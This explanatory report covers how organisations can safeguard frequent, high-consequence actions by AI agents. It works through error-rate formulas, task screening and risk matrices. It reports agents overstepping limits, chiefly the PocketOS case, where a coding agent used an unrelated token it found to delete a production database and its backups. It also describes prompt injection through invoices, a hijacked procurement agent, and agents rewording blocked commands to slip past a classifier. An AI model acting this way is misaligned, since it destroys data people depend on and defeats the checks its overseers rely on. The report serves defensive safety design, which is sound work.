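# Safeguards for frequent, high-consequence actions by AI agents

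## What frequent, high-consequence actions are, and why frequency matters

An AI agent is a language model that can use software to take actions. Organisations let agents take some actions that are frequent and can do serious harm if they go wrong, such as paying suppliers, deleting cloud resources, changing access rights and renewing prescriptions. Safeguards for these actions are the rules, automatic checks and human approvals that stop a bad action before it takes effect or limit the damage afterwards. The actions are hard to safeguard mostly because there are so many of them. An error rate that nobody would notice over a hundred actions causes regular harm over a million, and the obvious remedy, having a person approve each action, works badly at thousands of actions a day.

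### Agents, tools and calls

There is no agreed definition of an agent. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists common features: some independent planning, deciding and acting, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. A simpler definition is more useful for counting actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the AI developer's Claude models, treats an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, and analyses customers' agents one tool call at a time.

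A tool is a function outside the model that the agent can use, such as a payment system, a database or a web browser. A call, or invocation, is one use of a tool, such as one payment, one deletion or one shell command (a typed instruction to a computer's operating system). *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a structured call as one in which the agent names an operation and supplies its arguments. For a payment, the operation might be "release payment" and the arguments a supplier, a bank account, an amount and an invoice number. The payment system can confirm that the agent has permission to pay and that every field has the right form, but the form of an account number doesn't show whether the account belongs to the supplier. Zhu and Cai make the general point that arguments can be valid and still wrong, and that a series of permitted calls can produce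 a total that nobody permitted. For example, an agent could make five payments against one invoice, each below the company's limit.

### What makes a consequence high

The simplest part of an action's consequence is its size, meaning how much money, data or health is at stake in one call. The next is irreversibility, which is a poor guide on its own. Anthropic correctly counts an email to a customer as irreversible, but most such emails do no harm. IMDA focuses on changes that create obligations to others, such as a contract or a sale, because the organisation then needs somebody else's consent to undo them.

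Anthropic graded the actions of its coding agent, Claude Code, on a scale from 0 to 10 that combines the size of the harm with how reversible it is. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 0 is a fully reversible slip such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 is damage comparable to deleting rows from a live company database, and 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company, such as a leak of all its source code.

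A call's blast radius is the number of records, accounts, machines or people it can affect. This can easily be large, since one command can apply to everything that matches a pattern. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes a case, adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern that matched them and issued a delete, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic reports another internal case in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automatic check flagged the commands before they ran.

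Late discovery also makes mistakes harder to reverse. A company may still recover a misdirected payment if someone spots it the same afternoon, but probably not if it surfaces in the quarterly accounts. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes such a scenario. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's permissions, changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the logs delay detection because they look legitimate, with each payment made under a trusted agent's identity. Frequency makes late discovery worse, because an error that goes unnoticed for a month can be repeated many times in that month.

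The same guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An organisation that followed this strictly would not let an agent pay suppliers. Some organisations may already use agents for riskier tasks than the guidance advises. Anthropic found financial transactions and medical information among the riskiest groups of calls from its customers, though it could not tell which calls were simulations or tests.

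### How often the agent acts and how often it is dangerously wrong

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent releases 2,000 payments a day, or 730,000 a year, averaging $8,000 each. Suppose also that 1 in 10,000 of the payments it proposes is seriously wrong, such as a payment to a fraudster's account or a duplicate payment to a supplier. This example and its figures are hypothetical.

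The invocation rate is how many calls of a given kind the agent makes in a given time, here 2,000 a day. A dangerous call is a proposed call that would cause serious harm if it went through. The agent proposes 73 of those a year, or one every five days on average. This is the demand rate, which is how often the company needs its safeguard to work. The word "demand" comes from safety engineering. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* uses "demands" for the events a safety system must respond to. Standards in that field separate systems that face a demand less than once a year from those that face demands more often.

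The total delay, computing and reviewer time that a check requires grows with the invocation rate, while the amount of harm that gets past it depends on the demand rate. One rate can also change without the other. If the company cleans up its supplier records, the agent may propose fewer dangerous payments while paying just as many invoices. If an attacker hides instructions in an invoice and the agent follows them (prompt injection), the demand rate can jump while the number of payments hardly changes, so a manager who watches only the daily payment count would not notice.

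A small percentage of actions can also be a large number. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls from one developer's traffic, Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, were classed as apparently irreversible. This figure is not a demand rate, meaning how often a safeguard would need to step in, because most of those calls were presumably what somebody wanted.

### The two formulas

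A check is anything that can stop a call before it takes effect: a rule, a classifier (a model that sorts calls into safe and unsafe) or a person. Its miss rate is the share of dangerous calls that it lets through. The harm to expect over any period is then

**expected harmful calls = calls × share dangerous × miss rate**

With no check, the miss rate is 1, and the company should expect 730,000 × 1/10,000 × 1 = 73 harmful payments a year. A check that misses 10% of dangerous payments reduces this to 7.3. If the wrong payments are of average size and none of the money is recovered, the company loses $584,000 a year without the check and $58,400 with it. It pays out $5.84 billion a year, so it might reasonably decide to accept some of that loss. At the same volume and rates, an agent that renews prescriptions without a check would be expected to harm 73 patients a year.

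The other formula gives the chance that at least one harmful call gets through. Let *p* be the chance that a single call ends in harm, which is the share dangerous times the miss rate. The chance that one call does no harm is 1 − *p*. If the calls are independent, the chance that *n* calls in a row all do no harm is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and what remains is the chance of at least one harm:

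**chance of at least one harm in *n* calls = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

For the invented company this gives the following.

| Miss rate of the check | Harmful payments expected in a year | Chance of at least one in a day | In 30 days | In a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no check) | 73 | 18% | 99.8% | practically certain |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2% | 45% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 0.73 | 0.2% | 6% | 52% |
| 0.1% | 0.073 | 0.02% | 0.6% | 7% |

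A check that catches 99 in 100 seriously wrong payments still leaves the company with a roughly 50% chance each year of making at least one. If the company first ran a short trial of 1,400 payments with no check, the same formula gives an 87% chance that it would see no seriously wrong payment.

Zhu and Cai apply the same calculation to success. If an agent succeeds on one run with probability *p*, it succeeds on *k* runs in a row with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. They cite results from τ-bench, which tests agents on retail and airline customer service. The rate of consistent success over repeated attempts was well below the success rate on a single attempt.

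### When errors are not independent

Real errors often share a cause. Suppose the company's 73 dangerous payments all come in a single burst, on average once a year, after a faulty import shifts the bank details in the supplier file by one row. The expected number per year is still 73, because averages add up whether or not the errors are connected. With no check, the chance of harm on any given day falls from 18% to about 0.3%. More than a third of years pass without harm, so months without an incident are weak evidence that such a system is safe. But when a burst does happen, the company sends $584,000 to the wrong accounts at once.

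Zhu and Cai warn that correlated failures can make reliability worse than the independent calculation suggests. But if the average error rate stays the same, clustered errors make an unbroken run of successes more likely, as in the example. The warning applies fully when one error makes the next more likely. IMDA describes a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure, which causes later steps to reorder too much or too little stock.

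Dependence between the agent and its checks also matters. Two checks that each miss 10% of dangerous payments would together miss 1% if their errors were independent. If both rely on the same corrupted supplier file, they may miss the same payments, leaving the combined miss rate near 10%. Engineers call a single fault that defeats several safeguards at once a common-cause failure. Adding a second copy of the model as a reviewer does not solve the problem because, as Zhu and Cai point out, copies share training data, prompts and sources, so their errors correlate. The formula therefore needs the miss rate for the dangerous calls this agent actually proposes, given everything that has already gone wrong by then.

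### Why rare grave actions and frequent trivial ones are easier

Closing one of the company's bank accounts is more serious than any single payment, but it might happen only twice a year. Two people can each spend an hour checking a closure, including calling the bank, and this takes only four working hours a year. With so few closures to review, they can give each one their full attention. Even if 1 in 100 of the agent's proposed closures were wrong, a wrong one would occur about once every fifty years. An automatic classifier would add little here, and the company would never collect enough cases to measure its accuracy.

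Reading a file, by contrast, is something an agent may do all day with little consequence, since a mistaken read usually means only that the agent has to try again. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier handles approvals instead of the user, allows file reads and text searches without consulting the classifier because they cannot change anything. Reading a confidential file may itself disclose too much, but checking every read of an ordinary file would take time and catch very little.

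Neither treatment works for payments. Having two people spend an hour reviewing each of 2,000 daily payments would take 4,000 working hours a day, or 500 full-time staff. Allowing payments without review, as with file reads, would result in 73 serious errors a year.

### What a high rate does to the check itself

At high volume, even a small miss rate produces a steady number of harmful calls, as the table shows. Volume also wears down reviewers. A single reviewer working an eight-hour day would have 14 seconds for each of the company's payments, and would approve about 10,000 sound payments for every one that was seriously wrong. IMDA warns that continuous approval leads to alert fatigue and to automation bias, the habit of trusting whatever the machine proposes. The loss of attention from repeated approvals, usually called approval fatigue, can be severe. In Anthropic's study of its own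 product, paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were shown.

An automatic first check shortens the review queue but doesn't solve this problem, because it also stops some harmless calls. On real coding work, Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate (the share of harmless calls stopped) of 0.4% for the auto mode classifier, and a miss rate of 17% on a small set of 52 real dangerous actions. There is no reason to expect the same rates for payments, but they can serve as an illustration. At those rates, the check would stop about 2,920 harmless payments a year, or eight a day, and about 61 dangerous ones. Only one in 49 stopped payments would be dangerous. A reviewer who released every stopped payment would be right 98% of the time, and the company would be back to 73 harmful payments a year.

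## Choosing which actions get their own safeguards

An accounts-payable agent may be able to take hundreds of actions, and no company can design, test and staff a separate safeguard for each. A company has to pick the few that need one and leave the rest to general protections such as access permissions and logs. Oil refineries and chemical plants have had the same problem with human tasks since at least the 1990s, and most of their method carries over to agents.

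### Safety-critical task analysis

Only some of the jobs at a refinery can start a fire or let one spread. Safety-critical task analysis is a procedure for finding those jobs and working out how people might get them wrong. *Guidance on human factors safety critical task analysis* (2020), a handbook from the Energy Institute, the energy industry's professional body, defines a safety-critical task as one where human factors could cause or contribute to a major accident, or fail to reduce its effects. The analyst starts with the site's major hazards, such as overfilling a gas storage vessel, and lists the tasks that could lead to each. Because detailed study is slow, the analyst ranks the tasks first, then studies the highest-ranked ones by watching how people actually do the job and asking what would stop each possible mistake. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, expects the depth of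 the study to match the severity of a failure.

The list of actions that get their own safeguards should include more than those that can start an accident. UKOPA's *Safety Critical Task Analysis* (2025), a presentation for pipeline operators, also includes tasks that prevent an accident and tasks that can make one worse, such as alarm maintenance done poorly. For an agent that pays suppliers, the three kinds of task might be sending the payment, checking the bank details against the supplier's record, and deleting the logs that would reveal a fraud.

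Analysts also have to define each task at the right size. The Energy Institute considers "open valve" too narrow, because an analyst who studies only that step won't ask whether the worker went to the correct tank. "Draining operation" is too wide, since different tanks hold different substances and need different steps. "Draining an LPG tank" is about right. For an AI agent, "release payment" is too narrow because it leaves out how the agent chose the bank account, and "use the finance system" is too wide to analyse.

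For large sites, the Energy Institute describes an HSE scheme that scores each task on five questions:

1. How hazardous is the system?
2. How far does the task introduce sources of ignition?
3. How far does it change the way the plant is configured?
4. How much damage could result from doing it wrong?
5. How far does it involve defeating protection devices?

Users can adapt the questions. One chemical producer had no flammable stock, so it replaced the ignition question with one about materials that could harm the environment. For an agent, a sensible replacement might be how much text from outsiders it reads before it acts, since an invoice can contain hidden instructions. The question about protection devices needs no change, because an agent can also weaken a safeguard. If it raises the amount above which a person must approve a payment, no money is lost immediately, but larger payments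 can then go through without approval.

The method's scoring for unfamiliarity doesn't suit agents, because it gives frequent tasks fewer points. In an example scoring table from the Energy Institute, a task that an operator does less than once a month gets 3 points for unfamiliarity, and a task done weekly or more often gets 1. A company that copied the table would give its 2,000 daily payments the lowest unfamiliarity score. The scoring makes sense for people, who lose skill without practice. An agent doesn't lose skill between payments in that way, and more payments mean more chances of a bad one.

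### Listing what the credentials permit

The list of actions should start from the agent's credentials (the passwords and keys it can use), because these determine what it is able to do, whereas its instructions describe only what somebody intended. The list should include any credential the agent could find, as a company called PocketOS learned in April 2026.

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Jer Crane, says that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at the hosting company Railway. It used an API token, a string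 of characters that gives a program access to a service, which it had found in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it also allowed its holder to delete volumes.

The agent sent Railway a single "volumeDelete" request with the volume's identifier. The volume held the production database, the live data that customers depend on. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The backups Crane relied on were stored on the same volume, so they were deleted too. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories,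 calendars and emails.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the deletion. But it does fit the other facts.

### Checking the founder's account

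Crane published his post about 30 hours after the deletion, before he knew the outcome. Mahmoud Abdelwahab's statement for Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms the central facts: the agent found a token on the user's machine, nobody had told it to delete a database, and Railway carried out the request at once with no way to undo it.

Crane had lost less than he thought. Abdelwahab reports that Railway recovered all of the customer's data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reports the recovery. Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" even for customers who don't set up their own, which presumably made this possible. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. So the three-month-old copy was the newest one Crane could find. The rental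 firms were still disrupted for over 30 hours, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*.

Crane also complains that every Railway token has unlimited power. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already create tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and that this one had the widest scope available. He concedes that Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious. However, those limits only restrict where a token works, and Crane wanted one that could only change domains. A token limited to one project might still have been able to delete that project's database.

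TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* blames PocketOS for using the agent on live infrastructure instead of in a test environment. But Crane describes a staging task, and Abdelwahab's account of a token found on disk supports Crane. The difference is small in practice, because an agent that can read a production token has access to production, whatever task it is working on.

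Railway has since changed its API so that deletions wait 48 hours, as they already did in its web dashboard, and customers can undo them. It now delays the deletion of backups too. Another customer had run into the same problem on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In a thread on Railway's forum, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee told this customer that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent, and that the recovery period covered only the dashboard. Anyone screening actions at that point should have scored the API call as irreversible, even though PocketOS later got its data back, because no customer could have counted on recovering the data.

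### Splitting each tool by its arguments

Developers routinely create volumes for tests and delete them afterward. The request that deletes a test volume differs from the one that deleted PocketOS's database only in its identifier. A single entry for "delete volume" in the list would combine many harmless deletions with a possible disaster, and the average would look safe.

The list therefore needs a separate line wherever a change in the arguments changes the consequences. It is usually most useful to split by environment, amount of money, recipient and the number of records that a command matches. The route can also matter, as it did at Railway. The analyst should stop splitting when two lines would have about the same error rate and the same harm. For near-identical tasks, such as testing similar instruments, the Energy Institute suggests analysing one in full and checking the others for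 differences.

Splitting the invented company's payments into groups can show where serious errors are concentrated. Suppose that suppliers change their bank details 1,000 times a year, and that the company makes ten payments to each new account before anyone would notice a mistake. The company then makes 10,000 payments a year to new details and 720,000 to established accounts. If 50 of the year's 73 seriously wrong payments go to new details, 1.4% of payments account for about two-thirds of the serious errors. The error rate is 1 in 200 for payments to new details and about 1 in 31,000 for the rest, compared with 1 in 10,000 overall.

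Some calls are hard to score this way. Cursor gives the example of a command that runs a script, which may be safe or unsafe depending on what the script contains. The cautious approach is to score such a call by the worst thing the agent's credentials would let the script do.

### Why irreversibility is not enough

If an organisation put safeguards on every irreversible action and no others, its reviewers would probably spend much of their time on ordinary emails. In Anthropic's study of 998,481 tool calls, 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, agents making 100,000 calls a day would make roughly 800 irreversible ones, and one person spending a minute on each would need more than 13 hours.

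Screening tool calls by whether their changes can be undone would also miss some calls that matter. Anthropic had Claude score the risk of each call from 1 to 10 and averaged the scores within groups of similar calls. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, higher than deploying fixes to live websites, at 3.6. The screen could easily miss these retrievals because they change nothing in the database.

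Anthropic also found that 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and that 73% appeared to have a human involved. That leaves about 200,000 calls in the sample from agents with no apparent safeguard and about 270,000 with no apparent human involvement. The true amount of human involvement may be lower. When Anthropic checked some of Claude's ratings by hand, the ratings of no human involvement were nearly always correct, but some calls rated as having a human involved had none. However, customers may have had reviews that Anthropic couldn't see. Human involvement was also less common in complex work, at 67% of calls compared with 87% for the simplest tasks. The presence of a safeguard also doesn't show that it works, since PocketOS had written safety rules for its agent too.

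The study's method limits what a company can conclude from it. Privacy rules kept Anthropic from inspecting the data behind Claude's ratings, although it validated the ratings against internal data where it could. All the calls came from one provider's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half were for software engineering. Anthropic sampled individual calls, so agents that make many calls count for more in the results. It also judged each call in isolation and could not follow a sequence, such as several small payments that add up to a large one.

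Reversibility is especially hard to judge this way. A model looking at PocketOS's deletion request would probably not have known that the volume was in production, that the backups were on it, or that Railway's 48-hour delay didn't apply. Averaging makes rare disasters even harder to see, because one terrible call among a thousand routine ones barely changes the score. The 0.8% is best treated as a rough guide to how many calls look irreversible, and a company still has to score its own actions.

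### Estimating the harm

For each line on the list, the analyst needs to know how often the agent makes the call, how much harm a wrong call does, how much of that harm the company can undo, how many records or accounts the call can affect, and how long it would take someone to notice. *Tools Give Models Hands*, by the practitioner petermccannstrain, scores tools from 0 to 3 on similar properties, with fixed definitions so that two reviewers reach the same number. Scores like these are good for making reviewers consider each property, but adding them up would be a mistake because the properties multiply each other's effects. A call that touches one resource scores 1 for scope, and a call that touches several scores 2, whether it touches three or three thousand.

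It is better to estimate a loss directly:

**expected loss a year = calls a year × share harmful × loss per harmful call**

The loss per harmful call is the total damage the call causes, minus whatever the company can recover. Late discovery increases the loss. In the bank-details example, a wrong change costs nothing on the day it is made, but ten payments of $8,000 go to the wrong account before anyone notices, so the loss is $80,000.

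Expected loss is a poor guide to disasters because it averages them over years in which nothing happens. A 1-in-100 chance each year of losing $3 million has an expected cost of $30,000 a year, which looks minor next to the company's losses on payments. But losing $3 million could bankrupt a company with $2 million in reserve. Managers should therefore choose a loss they would not accept even once, and any action that could plausibly cause it should pass the screen, however rare that loss would be. For an agent that renews prescriptions, the unacceptable loss might be a single death.

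### The case against risk matrices

Many organisations would make this choice with a risk matrix, a grid that gives a rating, such as low, medium or high, to each combination of a frequency band and a severity band. Matrices are quick to use and easy to explain, but Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found serious mathematical faults in them. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (perhaps less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and it can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. The bands also depend on judgement, so two people may give opposite ratings to the same risk.

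Risk matrices produce their worst errors when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones tend to be rare. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain Cox's example of a two-by-two matrix. Suppose that frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, that "high" starts at 0.5, and that frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35. Both are low, so the matrix rates it low, and its risk (frequency times severity) is 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.7 has frequency 0.05. The matrix rates it medium because its severity is high, but its risk is only 0.035. With these numbers, every hazard rated medium has a lower risk than every hazard rated low, so a manager who addressed the highest-rated hazards first would do worse than one who chose at random.

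An agent's actions probably follow this pattern to some extent, since it often reads files and rarely closes a bank account. How much this matters in practice is less certain. Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's claim on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit, where frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81). The matrix's "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. But the matrix put none of the real infections in the wrong order, and the researchers could produce the error only by adding data points generated from a fitted curve. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

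For frequent actions, the loss of scale is the more serious problem. If the top band is "daily or more often", a payment that the agent makes once a day and one that it makes 2,000 times a day go in the same cell, although the expected losses differ by a factor of 2,000. Users also can't add up the ratings, a limitation for which Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard. No number of low risks makes a medium one, even though the danger from a frequent action is the sum of many low risks.

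Cox argues, in a passage that the publisher Wolters Kluwer quotes, that matrices are not good enough even to screen out minor risks, because their ratings can be worse than useless when more frequent risks tend to be less severe. Choosing a band in a matrix involves guessing, as does estimating most error rates. Multiplying guessed error rates gives false precision, but using a number lets someone multiply it by ten and see whether the decision changes.

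### A worked screen

The table applies the method to eight actions of the accounts-payable agent. The figures are hypothetical and assume no check on the agent's calls. An action qualifies if its expected loss is above $50,000 a year or one event could plausibly cost more than $1 million.

| Action | Calls a year | Harmful calls expected a year | Loss per harmful call | Expected loss a year | Largest plausible loss in one event | Passes? |
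|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a scratch file | 200,000 | 200 | $10 | $2,000 | $1,000 | No |
| Email a payment notice to a supplier | 100,000 | 100 | $20 | $2,000 | $20,000 | No |
| Pay a supplier's established account | 720,000 | 23 | $8,000 | $184,000 | $16 million | Yes, on both rules |
| Pay a supplier soon after its bank details change | 10,000 | 50 | $8,000 | $400,000 | $800,000 | Yes, on expected loss |
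| Change a supplier's bank details | 1,000 | 5 | $80,000 | $400,000 | $800,000 | Yes, on expected loss |
| Close one of the company's bank accounts | 2 | 0.02 | $200,000 | $4,000 | $500,000 | No |
| Raise the limit above which a person must approve a payment | 10 | 0.02 | $2 million | $40,000 | $2 million | Yes, on one event |
| Delete the volume that holds the payment records | None intended | 0.01 | $3 million | $30,000 | $3 million | Yes, on one event |

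The $16 million is a full day's payments, because a fault could misdirect all of them before anyone notices. Emailing a supplier and closing a bank account fail the screen because they fall below the two limits, although neither is easy to undo.

The two rows about bank details describe the same $400,000, because a wrong change causes the loss through the payments that follow. Both actions belong on the list, but the company should count the money once. It also shouldn't choose safeguards just by working down the list. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that this can fail to select the best set of safeguards when the risk reductions are uncertain and correlated. Here, phoning the supplier before each change might prevent most of the loss in both rows, and would take 1,000 calls a year. A second safeguard on the 10,000 payments would then have much less than $400,000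 of loss left to prevent.

Some of the error rates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the rates for scratch files, emails and account closures were ten times higher, the expected losses would be $20,000, $20,000 and $40,000, and all three actions would still fail the screen. The expected loss from deleting the payment records would be $300,000 at ten times the rate. That action passes anyway under the rule for single events, which is useful because nobody can measure how often an agent will do something it was never meant to do. If an action fails the screen but an experienced member of staff has a good reason to worry about it, the Energy Institute's advice for refineries applies, which is to analyse the action anyway and record the reason, without adjusting the scores to justify the analysis.

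An action that passes the screen doesn't always need a new check. The agent has no reason to delete the payment records, so the simplest safeguard is to remove its permission to delete them.

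## Estimating how often different kinds of agent take the action

Before switching on an agent, a company has to estimate how many calls it will make, and the method depends on what makes the agent act. A coding agent starts when a programmer makes a request, then keeps acting on the results of its own commands. An invoice starts a payment agent, and an alarm starts an agent that repairs servers. In each case the company needs a unit of exposure, which is something it can count to predict the number of dangerous calls.

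| Kind of agent | Unit of exposure | Trigger | Source of bursts | Do errors repeat across calls? | Safeguard this favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Session | A person's request, then the agent's own results | Retries and very long sessions | Within a session, because later steps build on earlier ones | Automatic check on every command, with narrow permissions |
| Payments and customer service | Case, such as an invoice or a refund | An invoice or a customer | Month-end, sales, service failures | Seldom, unless cases share a bad record or rule | Check of the one consequential call against independent records |
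| Operations | Alert | A fault in another system | One failure that sets off many alerts | Often, because one wrong diagnosis applies to many machines | Approval of the diagnosis, and a cap on machines changed at once |
| Scheduled monitoring | Scheduled run | The clock | Jobs set for the same minute, backlogs after downtime | In every run until someone notices | Read-only access, and an alarm on repeated actions |
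| Trading and physical control | Hour of operation | New prices or sensor readings | Volatile markets, reactions to the agent's own actions | Yes, faster than a person can react | Fixed limits and an automatic stop |
| Groups working in parallel | Task, counted across all the agents | Another agent, or a person who starts several sessions | Delegation to many agents at once | Often, because the agents share a model and instructions | One limit for the whole group |

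### Coding agents

Coding agents make many tool calls per session, and most are harmless. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) analysed a sample of 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot's coding agent from one week in June 2026. The median session had 13 tool calls and the mean was 43.6. Reading a file accounted for 35% of calls and running a terminal command for 17%, or about seven commands in an average session. Terminal commands are the calls most likely to cause a disaster, but the researchers didn't collect the calls' arguments, so we can't tell from their data how many commands were dangerous.

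A person who starts a session sees only some of what the agent then does. In the Copilot data, the agent initiated 87% of the calls to the language model, continuing by itself after a tool returned a result. This favours checking every command automatically, because a dangerous one could come at any point in a long chain.

Figures from one coding agent may not fit another. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) contains about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Its totals work out to 53 tool calls per session for Claude Code and 183 for Codex. The developers may have given the two products different work, but a company that used one product's average to estimate the other's would be off by a factor of more than three. Office agents vary even more. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues,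 2026) reports a median of 13 model calls per session for a Microsoft 365 research agent and one for an assistant.

Hours of use are a poor measure of how often coding agents act. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, but an open session is often idle. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined 24 hours of records from another coding agent and found that the median session spent only 20% of its lifetime executing. While executing, that session therefore made calls at five times its average rate over the whole session.

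### Payment and customer-service agents

A payment agent may look up the supplier, read the invoice and check the purchase order, but only one call moves money. Renewing prescriptions, which an AI system does in Utah, has the same pattern. To estimate how often an agent will take the action, the company should count cases, which it can usually do from existing business records before it deploys the agent.

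Actions have to be counted in the same unit as the error rate. Suppose the accounts-payable agent makes nine lookups for every payment. It then makes 7.3 million calls a year, of which 73 are dangerous, or 1 in 100,000. Multiplying the total number of calls in the log by the 1-in-10,000 rate for payments would give 730 dangerous calls, ten times too many.

Cases arrive in bursts, for example when many invoices fall due together, but the errors are often separate. One supplier's wrong account number doesn't affect another supplier's payment, so it is worth checking each payment against that supplier's record. Errors are not separate when they share a cause. If a customer-service agent misreads a refund rule, it can repeat the mistake for everyone who asks about it.

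### Operations agents

Operations agents restart servers, move traffic and add or remove computing capacity when an alert reports a fault. They act most often when systems are failing, which is also when their information is likely to be least reliable. A failed network link can make healthy servers look as if they have failed, and an agent that restarts them makes the outage worse.

The share of calls that are dangerous may rise with the number of calls. Suppose an agent makes 90% of its calls on normal days, when 1 in 100,000 is dangerous, and 10% during outages, when 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. About 1 in 9,200 calls is dangerous overall, and outages account for 92% of the dangerous ones. A company that measured this share only on normal days would underestimate the number of dangerous calls by a factor of about eleven.

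### Scheduled monitoring agents

A monitoring agent checks something at fixed times, such as whether a website is up or whether an urgent email has arrived. We can calculate almost exactly how often it runs from its schedule. An agent that runs every 30 minutes runs 17,520 times a year.

Many scheduled agents run more often than that. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers two weeks of activity on a general-purpose agent platform, where automated triggers started 36% of tasks. Automated work was spread more evenly over the day than work started by people. The researchers grouped repeated runs of the same automated job, and half of these recurring tasks were in groups where the typical gap between runs was 5.5 minutes or less.

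The danger is that an agent repeats an error because nobody checks between runs. Suppose a monitoring agent has permission to delete old log files and misjudges which ones are old. Over a twelve-hour night, it makes the same mistake 24 times if it runs every half hour and about 130 times if it runs every 5.5 minutes. If it only has permission to read and report, it produces the same number of wrong reports but deletes nothing.

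### Trading and physical-control agents

An agent that trades or controls a machine acts almost continuously, so its risk is better measured by dangerous events per hour of operation than by the number of commands it sends. A robot controller that sends 100 commands a second sends 360,000 an hour. Doubling the sampling rate doubles the number of commands but does not make the robot more likely to hit someone.

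Errors can compound because each action changes the prices or positions the agent responds to next. Losses can grow before anyone understands the problem, as they did at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. Nobody can approve orders or movements one at a time at this speed, so the agent needs fixed limits on what it can buy or how hard it can push, and an automatic stop when it reaches them.

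### Retries and loops

Counting jobs can badly underestimate the number of calls, because agents try again when something fails. In the Copilot data, 9% of turns (a user's message and everything the agent does in response) fell into a group with repeated failures. A typical turn in this group had 34 rounds of tool use, compared with seven in the largest group, where the agent mostly read files. Liu and colleagues also found that some tools that run commands or edit files had success rates as low as about 73%. At that rate, an agent that repeated the same call until it worked would need 1.37 attempts on average. Coding agents often change the command after reading the error message, so a retry can be a new action with new risks.

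Retrying a payment can be dangerous even when the original payment was correct. Suppose that for 1 in 1,000 of the company's payments, the bank pays the supplier but confirms too late, so the agent assumes the payment failed and sends it again. That adds two duplicate payments a day, or 730 a year, ten times the 73 seriously wrong payments in the original estimate. The payment system can prevent this by paying each reference number only once, provided every retry carries the same number as the original payment.

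Retries also give an agent more chances to get past a check. Suppose a check misses 10% of dangerous commands, and the agent rewords a blocked command and tries again. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of three versions gets through is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. With 20 attempts it is 88%. The real increase is probably smaller, because a classifier tends to judge similar commands alike. A limit on attempts is still useful, and Anthropic's Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

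An agent can also loop without any error, for example when two agents keep answering each other's messages. Some developers use a separate model call to detect sessions that are making no progress. These calls add to the cost of running the agent but aren't actions it takes, so a company that estimates actions by counting model calls should exclude them.

### Subagents and parallel sessions

An agent may delegate work to subagents, which are other agents that it starts and instructs. How much it delegates can depend on the model. In *AOS-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents handle changing workloads, Claude Opus delegated work 20 times on a 30-task workload, while DeepSeek never did. A log that records only the main agent's calls would include the 20 delegations but none of the subagents' actions. A company that changes its model should therefore measure the call rate again, even if the work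 stays the same.

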